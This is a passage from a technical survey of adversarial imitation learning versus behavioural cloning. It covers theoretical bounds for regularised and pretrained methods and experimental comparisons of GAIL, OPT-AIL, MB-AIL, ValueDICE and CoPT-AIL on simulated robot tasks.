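Maximum likelihood makes better use of the data, but local maxima can make the best reward hard to find. The min-max loss is easier to minimise but may need more demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can avoid both problems, even when there are few enough states to list in a table.

The 1/N rate also does not account for how many trials the learner needs, because it assumes that the learner can find the best policy for each reward. If the learner has to improve its policy gradually through trials, the no-regret scheme adds an optimisation error, typically of order 1/√K.

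### When the min-max route has an advantage

The imitation gap can shrink only as 1/√N even when the divergence shrinks as 1/N. With an entropy bonus and bounded rewards, π_r gives every action some probability, so an expert that fits the model exactly is always stochastic. For stochastic experts, the worst-case gap is proportional to the square root of the divergence.

There is a more direct bound if the true reward belongs to R. Let e_N again be the largest error in estimating the expert's value from the demonstrations. If the learner solves the regularised game exactly,

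imitation gap ≤ 2e_N + β · (largest possible difference in entropy between two policies).

With 100 steps and four actions, the entropy difference can be as large as 100 log 4 ≈ 139, so β must be below about 0.007 to keep the second term under 1. For linear rewards, e_N shrinks as 1/√N, and choosing β in proportion to 1/√N keeps the whole bound of order 1/√N. Setting β to zero removes the second term.

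This bound is useful when the expert's full behaviour is too complicated to learn, because the learner only has to match the expert's total reward for every r in R. The main example is the continuous-control problems of Simchowitz and colleagues, where a clone's errors can grow exponentially. A learner that knows the dynamics can predict when a policy will drift away from the expert, and if some reward in R penalises that drift, the policy player has to correct it.

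The bound requires known dynamics, an exact solution of the game and a true reward in R. A cloning guarantee requires none of these, but it does require a policy class that can approximate the expert well.

### Dually Regularized AIL

Zhou and colleagues study the more difficult case in which the learner has to discover the transitions through trials. Their algorithm, Dually Regularized AIL, penalises both players. The policy player minimises, and the reward player maximises,

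V_r(π^E) − V_r(π) + τ · KL(π) − (α/2) · Σ_h [ω · (expert's average of r_h²) + (1 − ω) · (learner's average of r_h²)].

KL(π) measures how far the learner's action probabilities are from those of a fixed reference policy, summed over an average episode. If the reference policy chooses actions uniformly at random, the KL term amounts to an entropy bonus. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, divides the reward penalty between the expert's state-action pairs and the learner's, and ω = 1/2 gives the equal weighting in LS-IQ. Rewards lie between −1 and 1.

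Each round has five steps:

1. Replace r by r + α(1 − ω)r²/2. The penalty on the learner's pairs depends on which pairs it visits, so the policy player has to take it into account.
2. Work backwards from the last step, fitting Q to all past transitions by least squares and adding a bonus where the data leave Q uncertain.
3. Multiply each action's reference probability by exp(Q/τ) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
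4. Run this policy for one episode.
5. Move the reward a small step towards separating the demonstrations from the new episode. A penalty on changes at observed pairs grows every round, so the steps get smaller.

As in other no-regret methods, the output is a random choice among the K policies.

### Where each penalty adds curvature

Suppose the reward player's payoff from a single state-action pair is g · r − r²/2, where r is the reward, g is the expert's occupancy minus the learner's, and r²/2 is the reward penalty. The best reward is r = g. If sampling error changes the estimate of g by e, the reward player chooses g + e and its payoff falls by e²/2. An error of 0.01 therefore lowers the payoff by 0.00005. Without the penalty, the best reward is 1 or −1 depending on the sign of g, and an error of 0.01 can flip the sign of the estimate and lower the payoff by up to 0.02.

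The algorithm uses the same N demonstrations in every round, so their sampling errors do not average out over the rounds, and each new reward depends on those errors. In their proof, Zhou and colleagues therefore bound the errors for all pairs of rewards at once. They use half the curvature to keep the reward updates stable and the other half to cancel the sampling noise. The demonstrations then contribute an error of order 1/N per round.

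Suppose two actions are equally good, and the policy penalty uses a uniform reference and τ = 1. If the learner overestimates one action by 0.1, it chooses that action with probability 0.525 instead of 0.5, which lowers the regularised objective by about 0.001. A learner without the penalty would always choose the overestimated action. If that action were really almost 0.1 worse, this learner would lose almost 0.1.

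This matters because the uncertainty about an action shrinks as 1/√n after n visits. Over 10,000 visits, the values of 1/√n add up to about 199, while their squares, 1/n, add up to less than 10. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the total planning loss therefore grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes when the reward is fixed. Zhou and colleagues extend the argument to a reward that changes every round.

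Adding the contributions of both players gives

regularised gap ≤ order of (1/K + 1/N),

for fixed α, τ and ω, ignoring logarithms and the sizes of the function classes. This holds even for a stochastic expert. The class of Q-functions must again satisfy a strong condition, similar to the one for OPT-AIL.

The bound depends heavily on the horizon. If the reward can reach 1 at each step, K is of order H⁵/ε for a regularised gap of ε, compared with H⁴/ε² for an ordinary imitation gap of ε with OPT-AIL. For 100 steps, these expressions are 10 billion and 100 million at ε = 1, and the first is smaller only when ε is below 0.01.

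### The regularised gap is not the imitation gap

The regularised gap measures how much the two players could gain in the penalised game if each changed only its own choice. It can be zero even when the learner does not match the expert.

In the one-state example, suppose the reference is uniform, α = τ = 1 and ω = 1/2. Even with unlimited demonstrations and trials, the learner's solution to the penalised game is to choose action 1 with probability 0.60, compared with the expert's 0.70. Reducing both α and τ to 0.1 raises the learner's probability to about 0.698.

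Foster and colleagues proved a 1/ε² lower bound on the number of demonstrations needed from a stochastic expert, and Li and colleagues proved one on the number of trials. The result does not contradict these bounds because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, both concern the imitation gap without penalties.

To bound the ordinary gap, note that the policy player could always have chosen the expert's policy. That choice reduces the difference in values to zero and costs at most τ · KL(π^E). The reward penalty is at most αH/2. If the true reward is in R, it follows that

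imitation gap ≤ regularised gap + τ · KL(π^E) + αH/2.

To reduce the gap to ε with this inequality, both τ and α must shrink in proportion to ε. But smaller penalties mean less curvature. In Zhou and colleagues' bound, the number of demonstrations contains the factor (1 + αω)²/(αω), which for ω = 1/2 rises from 4.5 at α = 1 to about 200 at α = 0.01. The number of trials contains the factors 1/α and 1/τ. Both numbers, N and K, are therefore of order 1/ε² again.

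*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds a similar change in a much simpler problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses among A options with unknown rewards. Ignoring logarithms, the learner's total regularised loss over T rounds is at most of order A/τ when the penalty strength τ is large and √(AT) when it is small. The two bounds are equal at τ = √(A/T), which is 0.01 for ten options and 100,000 rounds, and below that strength the penalty no longer improves the bound.

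A better reference policy can reduce part of the bias without weakening the penalty. If the reference in the one-state example already chooses action 1 with probability 0.7, the solution of the penalised game has exactly the same probability for any α and τ. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a cloned policy as the reference. If the clone is close to the expert and gives reasonable probability to every action the expert takes, KL(π^E) is small and τ does not have to shrink as much. The inequality above still requires a small α, although the one-state example shows that this inequality can overstate the bias.

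## Experiments: adversarial methods and cloning on the same demonstrations

Experimenters usually compare behavioural cloning with AIL on simulated robots that walk, run or hop. The expert is normally another program, trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. Experimenters give every method the same demonstrations and compare how much true reward the learned policies collect. With few demonstrations, the adversarial methods usually collect much more reward, though the size of the gap depends partly on how the experimenters prepared the demonstrations and trained the clone.

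### GAIL against cloning in 2016

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine tasks. They trained the experts with TRPO and used the same small policy network for every method. The table shows their results for six of the tasks, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. Each cell gives the score with the fewest demonstrations, followed by the score with the most.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL |
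|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 4 and 25 | −4 and 84 | 101 and 108 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 and 25 | 1 and 95 | 101 and 100 |
| Walker (two legs) | 4 and 25 | 0 and 24 | 73 and 102 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4 and 25 | 39 and 77 | 76 and 98 |
| Humanoid | 80 and 240 | 13 and 59 | 107 and 108 |
| Reacher (an arm) | 4 and 18 | 82 and 98 | 28 and 96 |

With four demonstrations, GAIL matched the expert on HalfCheetah and Hopper, where behavioural cloning did no better than a random policy. Reacher was the exception. With four demonstrations there, cloning did well, while GAIL scored only 28 with its entropy bonus and −61 without it.

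Some of the individual numbers are unreliable. Cloning scored 89 on Walker with 11 demonstrations but only 19 with 18, although more data should not make a method so much worse. For the larger robots, Ho and Ermon averaged over 50 episodes of a single trained policy, so one unlucky training run could explain the drop. They trained seven policies per setting only on Reacher and three classic control problems. On one of these, balancing a pole on a cart, GAIL got the maximum score of 200 from one demonstration, while cloning averaged 72.

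Cloning also had less data to train on, because Ho and Ermon set aside 30% of the state-action pairs to decide when to stop training the clone, while GAIL could use all of the pairs.

Adversarial methods do not always beat cloning. Ho and Ermon also tried the linear reward classes of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire, with as many environment steps as GAIL. Both did well on Hopper with four demonstrations, but on Ant they did worse than random actions at every dataset size. On HalfCheetah with 25 demonstrations, they scored 502 and 870 in raw reward, compared with 3,719 for cloning. The reward features were apparently too crude to describe how these robots should move.

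### Longer episodes on Hopper

Xu and colleagues varied episode length as well as the number of demonstrations. Their expert was a Hopper policy trained for a million steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), another reinforcement-learning algorithm. For the adversarial method, they modified the Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) code to use a total variation objective. The table shows the imitation gap with a single demonstration, averaged over five runs.

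| Steps per episode | Expert's total reward | Cloning's gap | Total-variation AIL's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 222 | 2.6 | 15.9 |
| 500 | 1,534 | 571 | −5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3,202 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,497 | 6,241 | −32 |

In 100-step episodes, cloning lost about 1% of the expert's reward and AIL about 7%. This difference is small compared with the variation between runs and may be due to chance, but AIL showed no advantage on short episodes. In 1,000-step episodes, cloning lost 79% of the reward and AIL only 1%.

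Cloning improved slowly with more demonstrations. With 1,000 steps per episode, its gap to the expert was 2,885 points with four demonstrations, 2,225 with seven and 1,397 with ten. AIL stayed within 16 points of the expert in all three cases. Cloning's gap grew from 2,543 with one demonstration to 2,885 with four, an increase too large to be explained by variation between runs. This suggests that the particular recordings, or how the clone was trained, mattered as well as the amount of data.

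### OPT-AIL and MB-AIL

Newer methods need far fewer environment steps than GAIL did. The original tests of OPT-AIL used eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, including running, standing and spinning an object with a finger. Each imitation method received 1, 4, 7 or 10 demonstrations from expert agents trained with DrQ-v2, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Interactive methods could also take 500,000 environment steps. Over five seeds, OPT-AIL clearly beat cloning. It also matched or beat IQ-Learn, FILTER and HyPE on every task. With one demonstration, it was the only method to reach or approach the expert's score on Finger Spin, Walker Run and Hopper Hop.

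Li and colleagues compared their own method, MB-AIL, with OPT-AIL, GAIL and cloning on three tasks, using 64 demonstrations and three seeds. The scores are total rewards.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

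On Hopper, cloning reached 79% of the expert's score and MB-AIL reached 96%. The differences were much larger on Humanoid, where cloning reached 6%, OPT-AIL 34% and MB-AIL 99%. MB-AIL needed about 60,000 to 120,000 steps to reach its best performance, compared with 210,000 to 320,000 for OPT-AIL.

GAIL's low score on Humanoid is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues do not report how many environment steps they allowed it. In 2016, GAIL matched the expert on an earlier version of the task with 80 demonstrations and 75 million steps. If Li and colleagues gave it a number of steps closer to MB-AIL's, the score measures how slowly GAIL learns rather than how well it can imitate.

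The cloning baseline may also have been too weak. It used two layers of 256 units, and MB-AIL's own policy failed at that width in the network-size experiment described earlier. A wider clone might have scored higher, though it would need a very large improvement to catch up on Humanoid.

### Thinned demonstrations

Ho and Ermon's demonstrations contained only about 50 state-action pairs each, although an episode on most of the robots can last 1,000 steps. They had thinned each trajectory, keeping separate steps instead of one continuous stretch. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) follows the same practice, which it describes as picking a random starting point among the first 20 steps and keeping every 20th step from there on.

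Thinning the recording to every 20th step discards 95% of it, but this harms AIL much less than it harms cloning. The remaining steps are still a representative sample of where the expert spends its time, which AIL is trained to match. The learner can then learn from its own episodes how to get from one recorded state to the next. Cloning uses no such episodes, so the actions for the missing steps have to be inferred from the recorded ones.

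A test by Yang and colleagues supports the first half of this explanation. They trained their adversarial method, Latent Wasserstein AIL, on one pair in ten. Its average score on four robots fell only from 99 to 96, where 100 is roughly expert level. Most of the loss came from Ant, where the score fell from 91 to 83. IQ-Learn averaged 20 on the same thinned data, so some methods that learn a reward may be much more sensitive to thinning. But the test did not include IQ-Learn on complete trajectories, so IQ-Learn may have done badly for another reason.

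### ValueDICE re-examined

The clearest evidence about thinning comes from a dispute over ValueDICE, which can learn with or without trials in the environment. Kostrikov and colleagues reported that it beat cloning on many tasks even when both used only the demonstrations. This was surprising because, in theory, no method that learns only from demonstrations can do much better than cloning in the worst case. In Kostrikov and colleagues' tests with trials, cloning usually failed with very few demonstrations but recovered the expert's policy from ten trajectories.

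Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), who also ran the Hopper tests above, repeated the comparison in *Rethinking ValueDice* with one complete trajectory and five seeds. They noticed that the clone did well early in training and then got worse. This is a sign of overfitting, where a network fits its few examples so closely that it handles new states badly.

A standard remedy is weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the network's weights. With a small amount of weight decay, cloning matched ValueDICE and performed close to the expert. ValueDICE already included a different penalty on its weights and performed poorly without it. The original comparison was therefore partly between a regularised method and an unregularised one.

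The network design also made cloning much worse in the original tests, because one network had to predict both the best action and how much to vary it. Li and colleagues replaced that network with one that outputs a single action and learns by minimising the squared error.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect similar results from the two methods. Without trials, ValueDICE's objective involves only states that the expert visited, so it doesn't constrain what the learner does elsewhere. If the discount factor γ is zero and there are few enough states to list in a table, the cloned policy is an optimal solution to this objective. They prove a stronger result for total-variation AIL on tasks of fixed length. Given one trajectory and a learner that must guess in every unvisited state, the cloned policy is the only optimal solution. AIL did better than cloning in the toy case from the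 first section because it knew the transition probabilities and could choose its action in the unvisited state.

With a complete trajectory, ValueDICE's learning curves looked much the same with and without trials. When Li and colleagues instead gave it ten trajectories with only every 20th step kept, it failed even with trials, while DAC still worked. They suspect that ValueDICE became unstable because it lacks a target network, a slowly updated copy of the value network that DAC uses to stabilise training. This is plausible, but the two algorithms also differ in other ways, so the cause remains uncertain.

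These results are hard to reconcile with the large cloning gaps on Hopper. Xu and colleagues built their clone in the same way as the ValueDICE study, where cloning nearly matched the expert from one complete trajectory on the same family of simulated robots. Yet their Hopper clone lost 79% of the expert's reward. Thinning the trajectories would explain the difference, but Xu and colleagues do not specify whether they did this. The two studies also used different experts. The gap of 2,543 may therefore reflect how the data were prepared as much as a weakness of cloning.

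### Why simulated robots can be easy to clone

Complete trajectories are so useful in these tests partly because the simulators are almost deterministic. If the same action in the same state always led to the same next state, a clone that started where a demonstration started and copied its actions exactly would repeat the whole episode. It would never reach an unfamiliar state, so its errors could not compound, and only an unfamiliar starting state could cause a mistake.

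For small, finite problems with a deterministic expert, this reduces the bound on cloning's gap from order |S|H²/N to order |S|H/N. With 20 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, that is 0.2 instead of 20. A simulated robot has continuous states, so no clone copies the expert exactly, but the robot's starting positions vary only a little. The argument no longer applies if the demonstrations are thinned, because they then omit most of the states along each trajectory.

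Li and colleagues recommend tests with random transitions and more varied starting states. They also cite Spencer and colleagues (2021), who criticise the same benchmarks for being realizable, meaning that the learner can represent the expert's policy. This is a reasonable assumption when the expert is itself a neural network with the same observations as the learner. A human expert may be less consistent and may react to things the learner cannot observe. Good cloning results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well cloning copies people.

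### Episodes that end when the robot falls

On Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, an episode can end early if the robot falls or leaves its normal range of positions. A clone can then lose most of its reward after one early mistake. Ending episodes early can also help an adversarial learner, because some learned rewards favour staying upright whatever the expert did, as in the DAC test without demonstrations.

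Early episode endings cannot explain every result. HalfCheetah's episodes always run to full length, yet GAIL's lead over cloning with four demonstrations was as large there as on Hopper. OPT-AIL also beat cloning on the DeepMind Control tasks, which run for a fixed time. In the Hopper tests by Xu and colleagues, the adversarial learner used DAC's code, which was designed to remove the bias from early endings.

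### What the extra environment steps buy

All these comparisons give both methods the same demonstrations, but only AIL also interacts with the environment during training. On Hopper in 2016, GAIL used 25 million steps of interaction, equivalent to 25,000 full-length episodes. It matched the expert with 4 demonstrations, while cloning came close with 25, so the interaction saved roughly 21 demonstrations. Using that much interaction to save so few demonstrations makes sense in a fast simulator but is a very poor choice on a physical robot.

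The trade-off looks better on Humanoid, where cloning still scored only 59 after the number of demonstrations was tripled from 80 to 240. With 75 million steps, GAIL achieved a result that cloning did not reach with any dataset in the study.

MB-AIL needs little practice in the environment. Its 60,000 steps on Hopper equal 60 full episodes, slightly fewer than the 64 demonstrations it received. Giving cloning another 60 demonstrations instead would test whether practice or expert data adds more per episode, but Li and colleagues did not run this comparison. The step count excludes the computation MB-AIL uses to train its models of the environment and practise inside them.

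### How the results compare with the theory

The Hopper results fit the theory of problems with a trap. When the episode length doubled from 500 to 1,000 steps, cloning's gap grew by a factor of 4.5, close to the factor of 4 expected from H² growth. At longer lengths, the gap grew more slowly because the clone had little reward left to lose. AIL's gap did not grow steadily with episode length, as the theory also predicts.

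Foster and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their cloned policy for a walking robot did no worse on longer episodes once they rescaled the reward. Their theory is still consistent with the Hopper result, because with a single demonstration their bound is larger than the maximum reward. Differences in the robot, the expert and how the clone was trained may also help explain the conflicting results.

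Xu and colleagues also tested the disconnected problem, where the agent never leaves its starting state. With 100 possible starting states, 100 steps and one demonstration, total-variation AIL and GAIL both had a gap of 49.5. The average gap for cloning, calculated by hand, is also 49.5, because cloning has not seen the starting state in 99% of episodes and then guesses wrongly half the time. With 100 demonstrations, both adversarial methods had a gap of about 18, and the same calculation gives 18.3 for cloning. As the theory predicts, access to the environment's transitions did not help the adversarial methods.

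A small grid experiment by Li and colleagues tests another prediction, that AIL benefits from a small reward class. An agent had 20 steps to reach and stay in a corner of a 9-by-9 grid where it could earn reward, and its moves often went in the wrong direction. Given one demonstration, the clone copied the expert's actions where it could and acted at random elsewhere. The interactive learner rewarded itself for state-action pairs in the demonstration, and practised. The two did about equally well when each of the 81 cells had its own reward, but the interactive learner did much better when neighbouring cells shared a reward, leaving as few as nine regions.

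With nine regions, the interactive learner also stayed ahead at every level of randomness in the moves. This is compatible with the theory that random environments favour cloning, because that theory concerns how many demonstrations each method needs to reach a very small gap. The experiment is only indirect evidence about AIL, because a simple rule, rather than an adversary, set the learner's rewards.

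The theory is much less useful for predicting how much interaction with the environment a method needs. OPT-AIL's bound on the number of episodes contains the factor H²/ε². For episodes of 1,000 steps and a gap of 1% of the maximum reward, this factor alone is 10 billion. In the paper's experiments, though, OPT-AIL came close to the expert's performance on several tasks with 500,000 steps, or about 500 episodes.

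## Experiments: which parts of the algorithm matter, and starting from a cloned policy

Adversarial algorithms with different names usually also differ in many smaller ways, such as network size or how the code rescales inputs, so when one beats another, it is hard to tell which difference was responsible. To find out, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, wrote one configurable program that covered most of the AIL family and trained more than 500,000 agents with it.

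The program offered more than 50 choices, including four reinforcement-learning algorithms and seven ways to regularise the discriminator. Each training run used randomly chosen settings. The tasks used five simulated walking and running robots and a simulated five-fingered hand that had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. Every agent learned from 11 demonstrations, with only every 20th state-action pair kept.

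Orsini and colleagues judged each setting by the 95th percentile of the scores of all runs that used it. This is roughly the score someone could expect after trying 13 random combinations of the other settings. Each score was an average over the whole of training, so learning quickly also raised it.

### What made a difference

Observation normalisation, which rescales each input to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, had one of the largest effects. It often mattered more than the choice of reward function or reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. A difference between the published results of two AIL algorithms could therefore be partly due to a preprocessing step that neither paper discusses.

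The three reinforcement-learning algorithms that reuse old data differed little from each other, and all needed far fewer environment steps than PPO, which mostly discards old data. AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), worked better than the other rewards when the demonstrations came from trained agents and absorbing states had removed the bias towards long or short episodes.

Adding expert data to the policy's own training batches improved performance very little, and on Humanoid it hurt performance even at a ratio of one expert transition to 256 of the learner's. Ren and colleagues saw a much larger benefit from a similar mixture in their maze, where reward was hard to find. Orsini and colleagues suggest that expert data helps mainly in such cases, whereas a discriminator already gives some reward almost everywhere.

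### Regularising the discriminator

A discriminator that memorises the few expert pairs can output a D close to 0 for every pair from the learner. The reward −log(1 − D) might then be 0.001 for a bad action and 0.002 for a better one, which gives the policy little to learn from.

Spectral normalisation, which rescales the network's weights so that its output cannot change too quickly, was the best remedy overall. Three others came close: a gradient penalty, which discourages steep changes in the output; weight decay; and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Weight decay and dropout are standard in supervised learning, but Orsini and colleagues had not seen them used in AIL.

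Regularisation made little or no difference on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* had concluded from a single configuration that a gradient penalty was necessary. The larger study found that an unregularised discriminator could also work if its learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Regularisation mattered more on Humanoid and the hand tasks.

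This ranking does not hold for every kind of task. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested GAIL on three simplified Atari games, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. GAIL averaged 0.85 without a regulariser, 0.73 with a gradient penalty and 0.32 with spectral normalisation. They used the settings from the 2021 study, so tuning them for the games might improve the result for spectral normalisation.

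Chirra and colleagues were mainly looking for a better reward formula. A language model proposed 200 candidates, and they trained a policy with each to see which came closest to the expert's behaviour. The winning formula simplifies to

r = D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²).

For a pair typical of random behaviour, D is about 0.12. GAIL's reward for this pair is 0.13, or 18% of its reward for a pair that both agents visit equally often. The new reward is 0.002, less than 1% of its value for a pair visited equally often. On other games and on simulated robots, the new reward did better than GAIL's on average. However, it beat GAIL's under only three of the five regularisation settings, so which reward formula is best depends on the regularisation.

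Stable training does not guarantee good imitation. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes a benchmark based on a game with pegs and a ball, where GAIL was trained with several stabilising measures. The discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68, close to the 0.69 expected from random guessing. A learner that matched the expert would produce the same loss, but this one played badly. The discriminator had learned that experts stay near the ball, but its input covered only one moment at a time, so it could not assess how play developed.

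### Trained agents and human demonstrators

Orsini and colleagues used demonstrations from both trained agents and people for the door and hammer tasks, and several conclusions depended on the source. With human data, GAIL's reward −log(1 − D) beat AIRL's, the discriminator worked better when it ignored the expert's actions, and regularisation mattered more. Smaller discriminators with lower learning rates also did better, which suggests that discriminators overfit more easily to human habits.

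People sometimes pause to think, so the most common recorded action in a state may be to do nothing. They could also stop whenever they thought the task was finished, while the learner always had to act for exactly 200 steps. The learner may therefore have been unable to match the human occupancies. If the learner visits a state-action pair that the expert never does, a perfect discriminator makes the reward minus infinity in AIRL and zero in GAIL. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this makes GAIL's reward more forgiving when an exact match is impossible.

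It is hard to know how general these differences are from only two tasks and an unusual recording procedure. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) adds some evidence from human demonstrations of a robot arm lifting, placing and fitting objects together. Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which does well on simulated walking, struggled with the harder of these tasks.

### Cloning first and playing the game afterwards

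An adversarial learner normally begins by acting at random. When they introduced GAIL, Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a cloned policy instead, but later experiments have repeatedly found little benefit. In the 2021 study, the cloned policy usually got worse soon after adversarial training began, and the overall gain was very small on most tasks.

Jena, Liu and Sycara (2020), in *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning*, found that starting GAIL from a cloned policy could even make the final policy worse. The table shows total rewards averaged over three training runs. Its last column shows their alternative, which adds a cloning term to GAIL's loss.

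| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | Cloning, then GAIL | GAIL with cloning term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,067 | 2,967 | 2,733 | 1,238 | 3,942 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,501 | −389 | 4,547 | 3,808 | 4,558 |
| Hopper | 3,593 | 1,776 | 3,036 | 14 | 3,554 |
| Walker2d | 6,513 | 789 | 6,718 | 712 | 6,800 |

A random policy scores 15 on Hopper, so adversarial training wiped out everything the clone had learned there. The same happened in a grid world where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door. The agent's score dropped to zero after the cloning stage and never recovered.

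The usual explanation for why a cloned policy gets worse is that a new discriminator produces random rewards, which push the policy away from what it has learned. Watson and colleagues saw cloned policies deteriorate quickly in IQ-Learn and blamed its random initial reward. But Jena and colleagues had already trained their discriminator to tell the expert from the clone, and the policy still did badly.

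Another likely cause is the critic, the network that estimates how much reward will follow an action, because it also starts untrained. *Watch and Match* (2022) computes the reward by comparing the learner's trajectory directly with the demonstrations, so there is no discriminator to initialise, but a cloned policy with an untrained critic still lost the behaviour it had learned. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) reports a similar early drop in performance in ordinary reinforcement learning when the pretrained policy is weak.

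### Adding a cloning term to the loss

Jena and colleagues keep cloning active during adversarial training instead of finishing it beforehand. In round t, the policy minimises

α_t · (cloning loss) + (1 − α_t) · (GAIL's policy loss), with α_t = 0.933^t.

The weight α_t starts at 1 and halves every ten rounds, so it is about 0.03 after 50 rounds. Early on, the policy mainly copies the expert while the discriminator learns from the policy's improving episodes. Later, training is almost pure GAIL.

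In tests with a single demonstration, a declining weight α_t gave both fast learning and the best final score. A large fixed weight also made learning faster, but it lowered the final score because the policy overfitted the demonstration.

On a car-racing game played from images, where the expert scored 740, the combined method scored 733, compared with 695 for cloning, 420 for GAIL and 595 for cloning followed by GAIL. The combined method learned at least ten times faster than GAIL, but its lead over plain cloning was small compared with the variation between runs. Cloning is hard to beat in this game because most of the track requires little planning.

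*Watch and Match* also keeps the policy close to the demonstrations at first and gradually relaxes this constraint. But a cloning term may not remove the early drop completely. In the 2025 experiments on ordinary reinforcement learning, it only made the drop smaller, because the policy still had to adjust to a changing critic.

### Policy error and reward error

Xu and colleagues (2026) explain theoretically why cloning the policy is not enough. They study problems with few states. In each round, the policy changes by a small step, and the reward player then picks the reward that best separates the demonstrations from the new policy. The algorithm returns one of the K policies, chosen at random.

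As before, L(π, r) is the expert's lead over π under reward r, and e_N is the largest error in estimating the expert's value from N demonstrations. Let r* be the true reward. The argument has four steps:

1. The imitation gap is the average of L(π_k, r*) over the K rounds. Split each term into L(π_k, r_k), the lead under the reward in use, and the remainder L(π_k, r*) − L(π_k, r_k).
2. From round 2 onwards, r_k is the best reply to π_k, so the true reward cannot show a larger lead except through estimation error. These remainders contribute at most 2e_N to the average.
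3. In round 1, the reward is not a reply to the policy, so its remainder can be large. Divided by K, this is the reward error.
4. The leads L(π_k, r_k) add up to at most KL/η + ηKH³/2. Here η is the step size and KL is the divergence of the expert's action probabilities from those of the starting policy, summed over an average episode. The first part, divided by K, is the policy error.

Together these give

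imitation gap ≤ [L(π₁, r*) − L(π₁, r₁)]/K + 2e_N + KL/(ηK) + ηH³/2.

Cloning reduces the KL term to order |S||A|H/N but has no effect on a random r₁, so Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward error is the main obstacle.

The bound alone only weakly supports this conclusion. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward error is at most 2H/K. With 20 states, two actions, 100 steps, 4,000 demonstrations and 10,000 rounds, this limit is 0.02, while the contributions from the demonstrations and the policy are each of order 10. The reward error is so small because the theory replaces the random reward with a best reply after one round. In practice, the discriminator learns gradually, so a bad initial reward can misdirect policy updates for much longer.

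### The cloned policy as a starting reward

The fix is to start the reward player from a better reward too. The true reward is unknown, but a shaped version of it is enough, because reward shaping doesn't change the difference in value between any two policies.

Suppose the expert is optimal for the true reward with an entropy bonus of coefficient 1. By the formulas behind IQ-Learn, log π_h^E(a | s) is then Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s). Writing Q_h as the reward plus the average value of the next state s′ gives

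log π_h^E(a | s) = r*_h(s, a) − V_h(s) + (average of V_(h+1)(s′)).

This has exactly the form of reward shaping, with Φ = V. The log-probability of the expert's action is therefore a shaped version of the true reward. Cloning estimates this probability, so the starting reward can be

r_h¹(s, a) = log π_h^BC(a | s).

Xu and colleagues call the resulting method CoPT-AIL, short for AIL with policy-reward co-pretraining. It runs cloning once, uses the cloned policy as the starting policy and a separate copy of it to initialise the reward, then updates both with ordinary adversarial training. In the one-state example, where the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.7, the true reward difference between the two actions is 0.85. A clone that takes action 1 with probability 0.6 gives a difference of 0.41, which is too small but has the right sign.

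Watson and colleagues had already used a cloned policy as a reward, mostly keeping it fixed during later training. Their reward is the log-probability of an action under the cloned policy minus its log-probability under a reference policy. It is positive for the expert's actions in familiar states and close to zero in unfamiliar ones, which draws the learner back towards the demonstrations. This design required a special network, because an ordinary one can give arbitrary probabilities far from its training data. The method could improve on a poor clone learned from a single demonstration, but it failed on a task where cloning also failed despite plentiful demonstrations.

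### What the starting reward saves

With this starting reward, the remainder in round 1 is the divergence of the expert's action probabilities from the clone's, averaged over states the expert visits, plus the divergence of the clone's from the expert's, averaged over states the clone visits. In the one-state example, the two divergences are 0.022 and 0.023.

The demonstrations limit the first divergence directly, but the clone may also visit states that the demonstrations hardly cover. Xu and colleagues account for this with a coverage constant C. For each state and step, they divide the clone's probability of being there by the expert's, and C is the largest of these ratios. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the imitation gap is then at most

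C|S||A|H²/(KN) + √(|S||A|H⁴/(KN)) + √(|S||A|H²/N).

If the clone and the expert visit every state equally often, C is 1. If the expert falls over in one episode in 100,000 and the clone in one in 100, C is at least 1,000. In the toy case, the expert is deterministic and never enters a trap, so C is infinite if the clone can fall in. Assuming that the expert acts with some randomness keeps C finite, but it can still be large. The guarantee is therefore weakest when distribution shift affects the clone most, which is also when adversarial training is most useful.

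In the 20-state problem, the first term is smaller than the 2H/K for a random reward only if N exceeds about 2,000·C. With C = 1,000, that is about 2 million demonstrations.

The larger theoretical saving comes from the second term, which depends on the cloned policy. The corresponding term in Shani and colleagues' bound without pretraining is √(H⁴/K). With 4,000 demonstrations, the new term is ten times smaller, so the same accuracy takes about a hundredth as many rounds. Both figures are for a learner that can calculate Q exactly for its current policy, so they leave out the episodes needed for exploration.

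The third term does not contain K, so neither pretraining nor further practice reduces it. CoPT-AIL therefore mainly saves environment interaction, not expert data.

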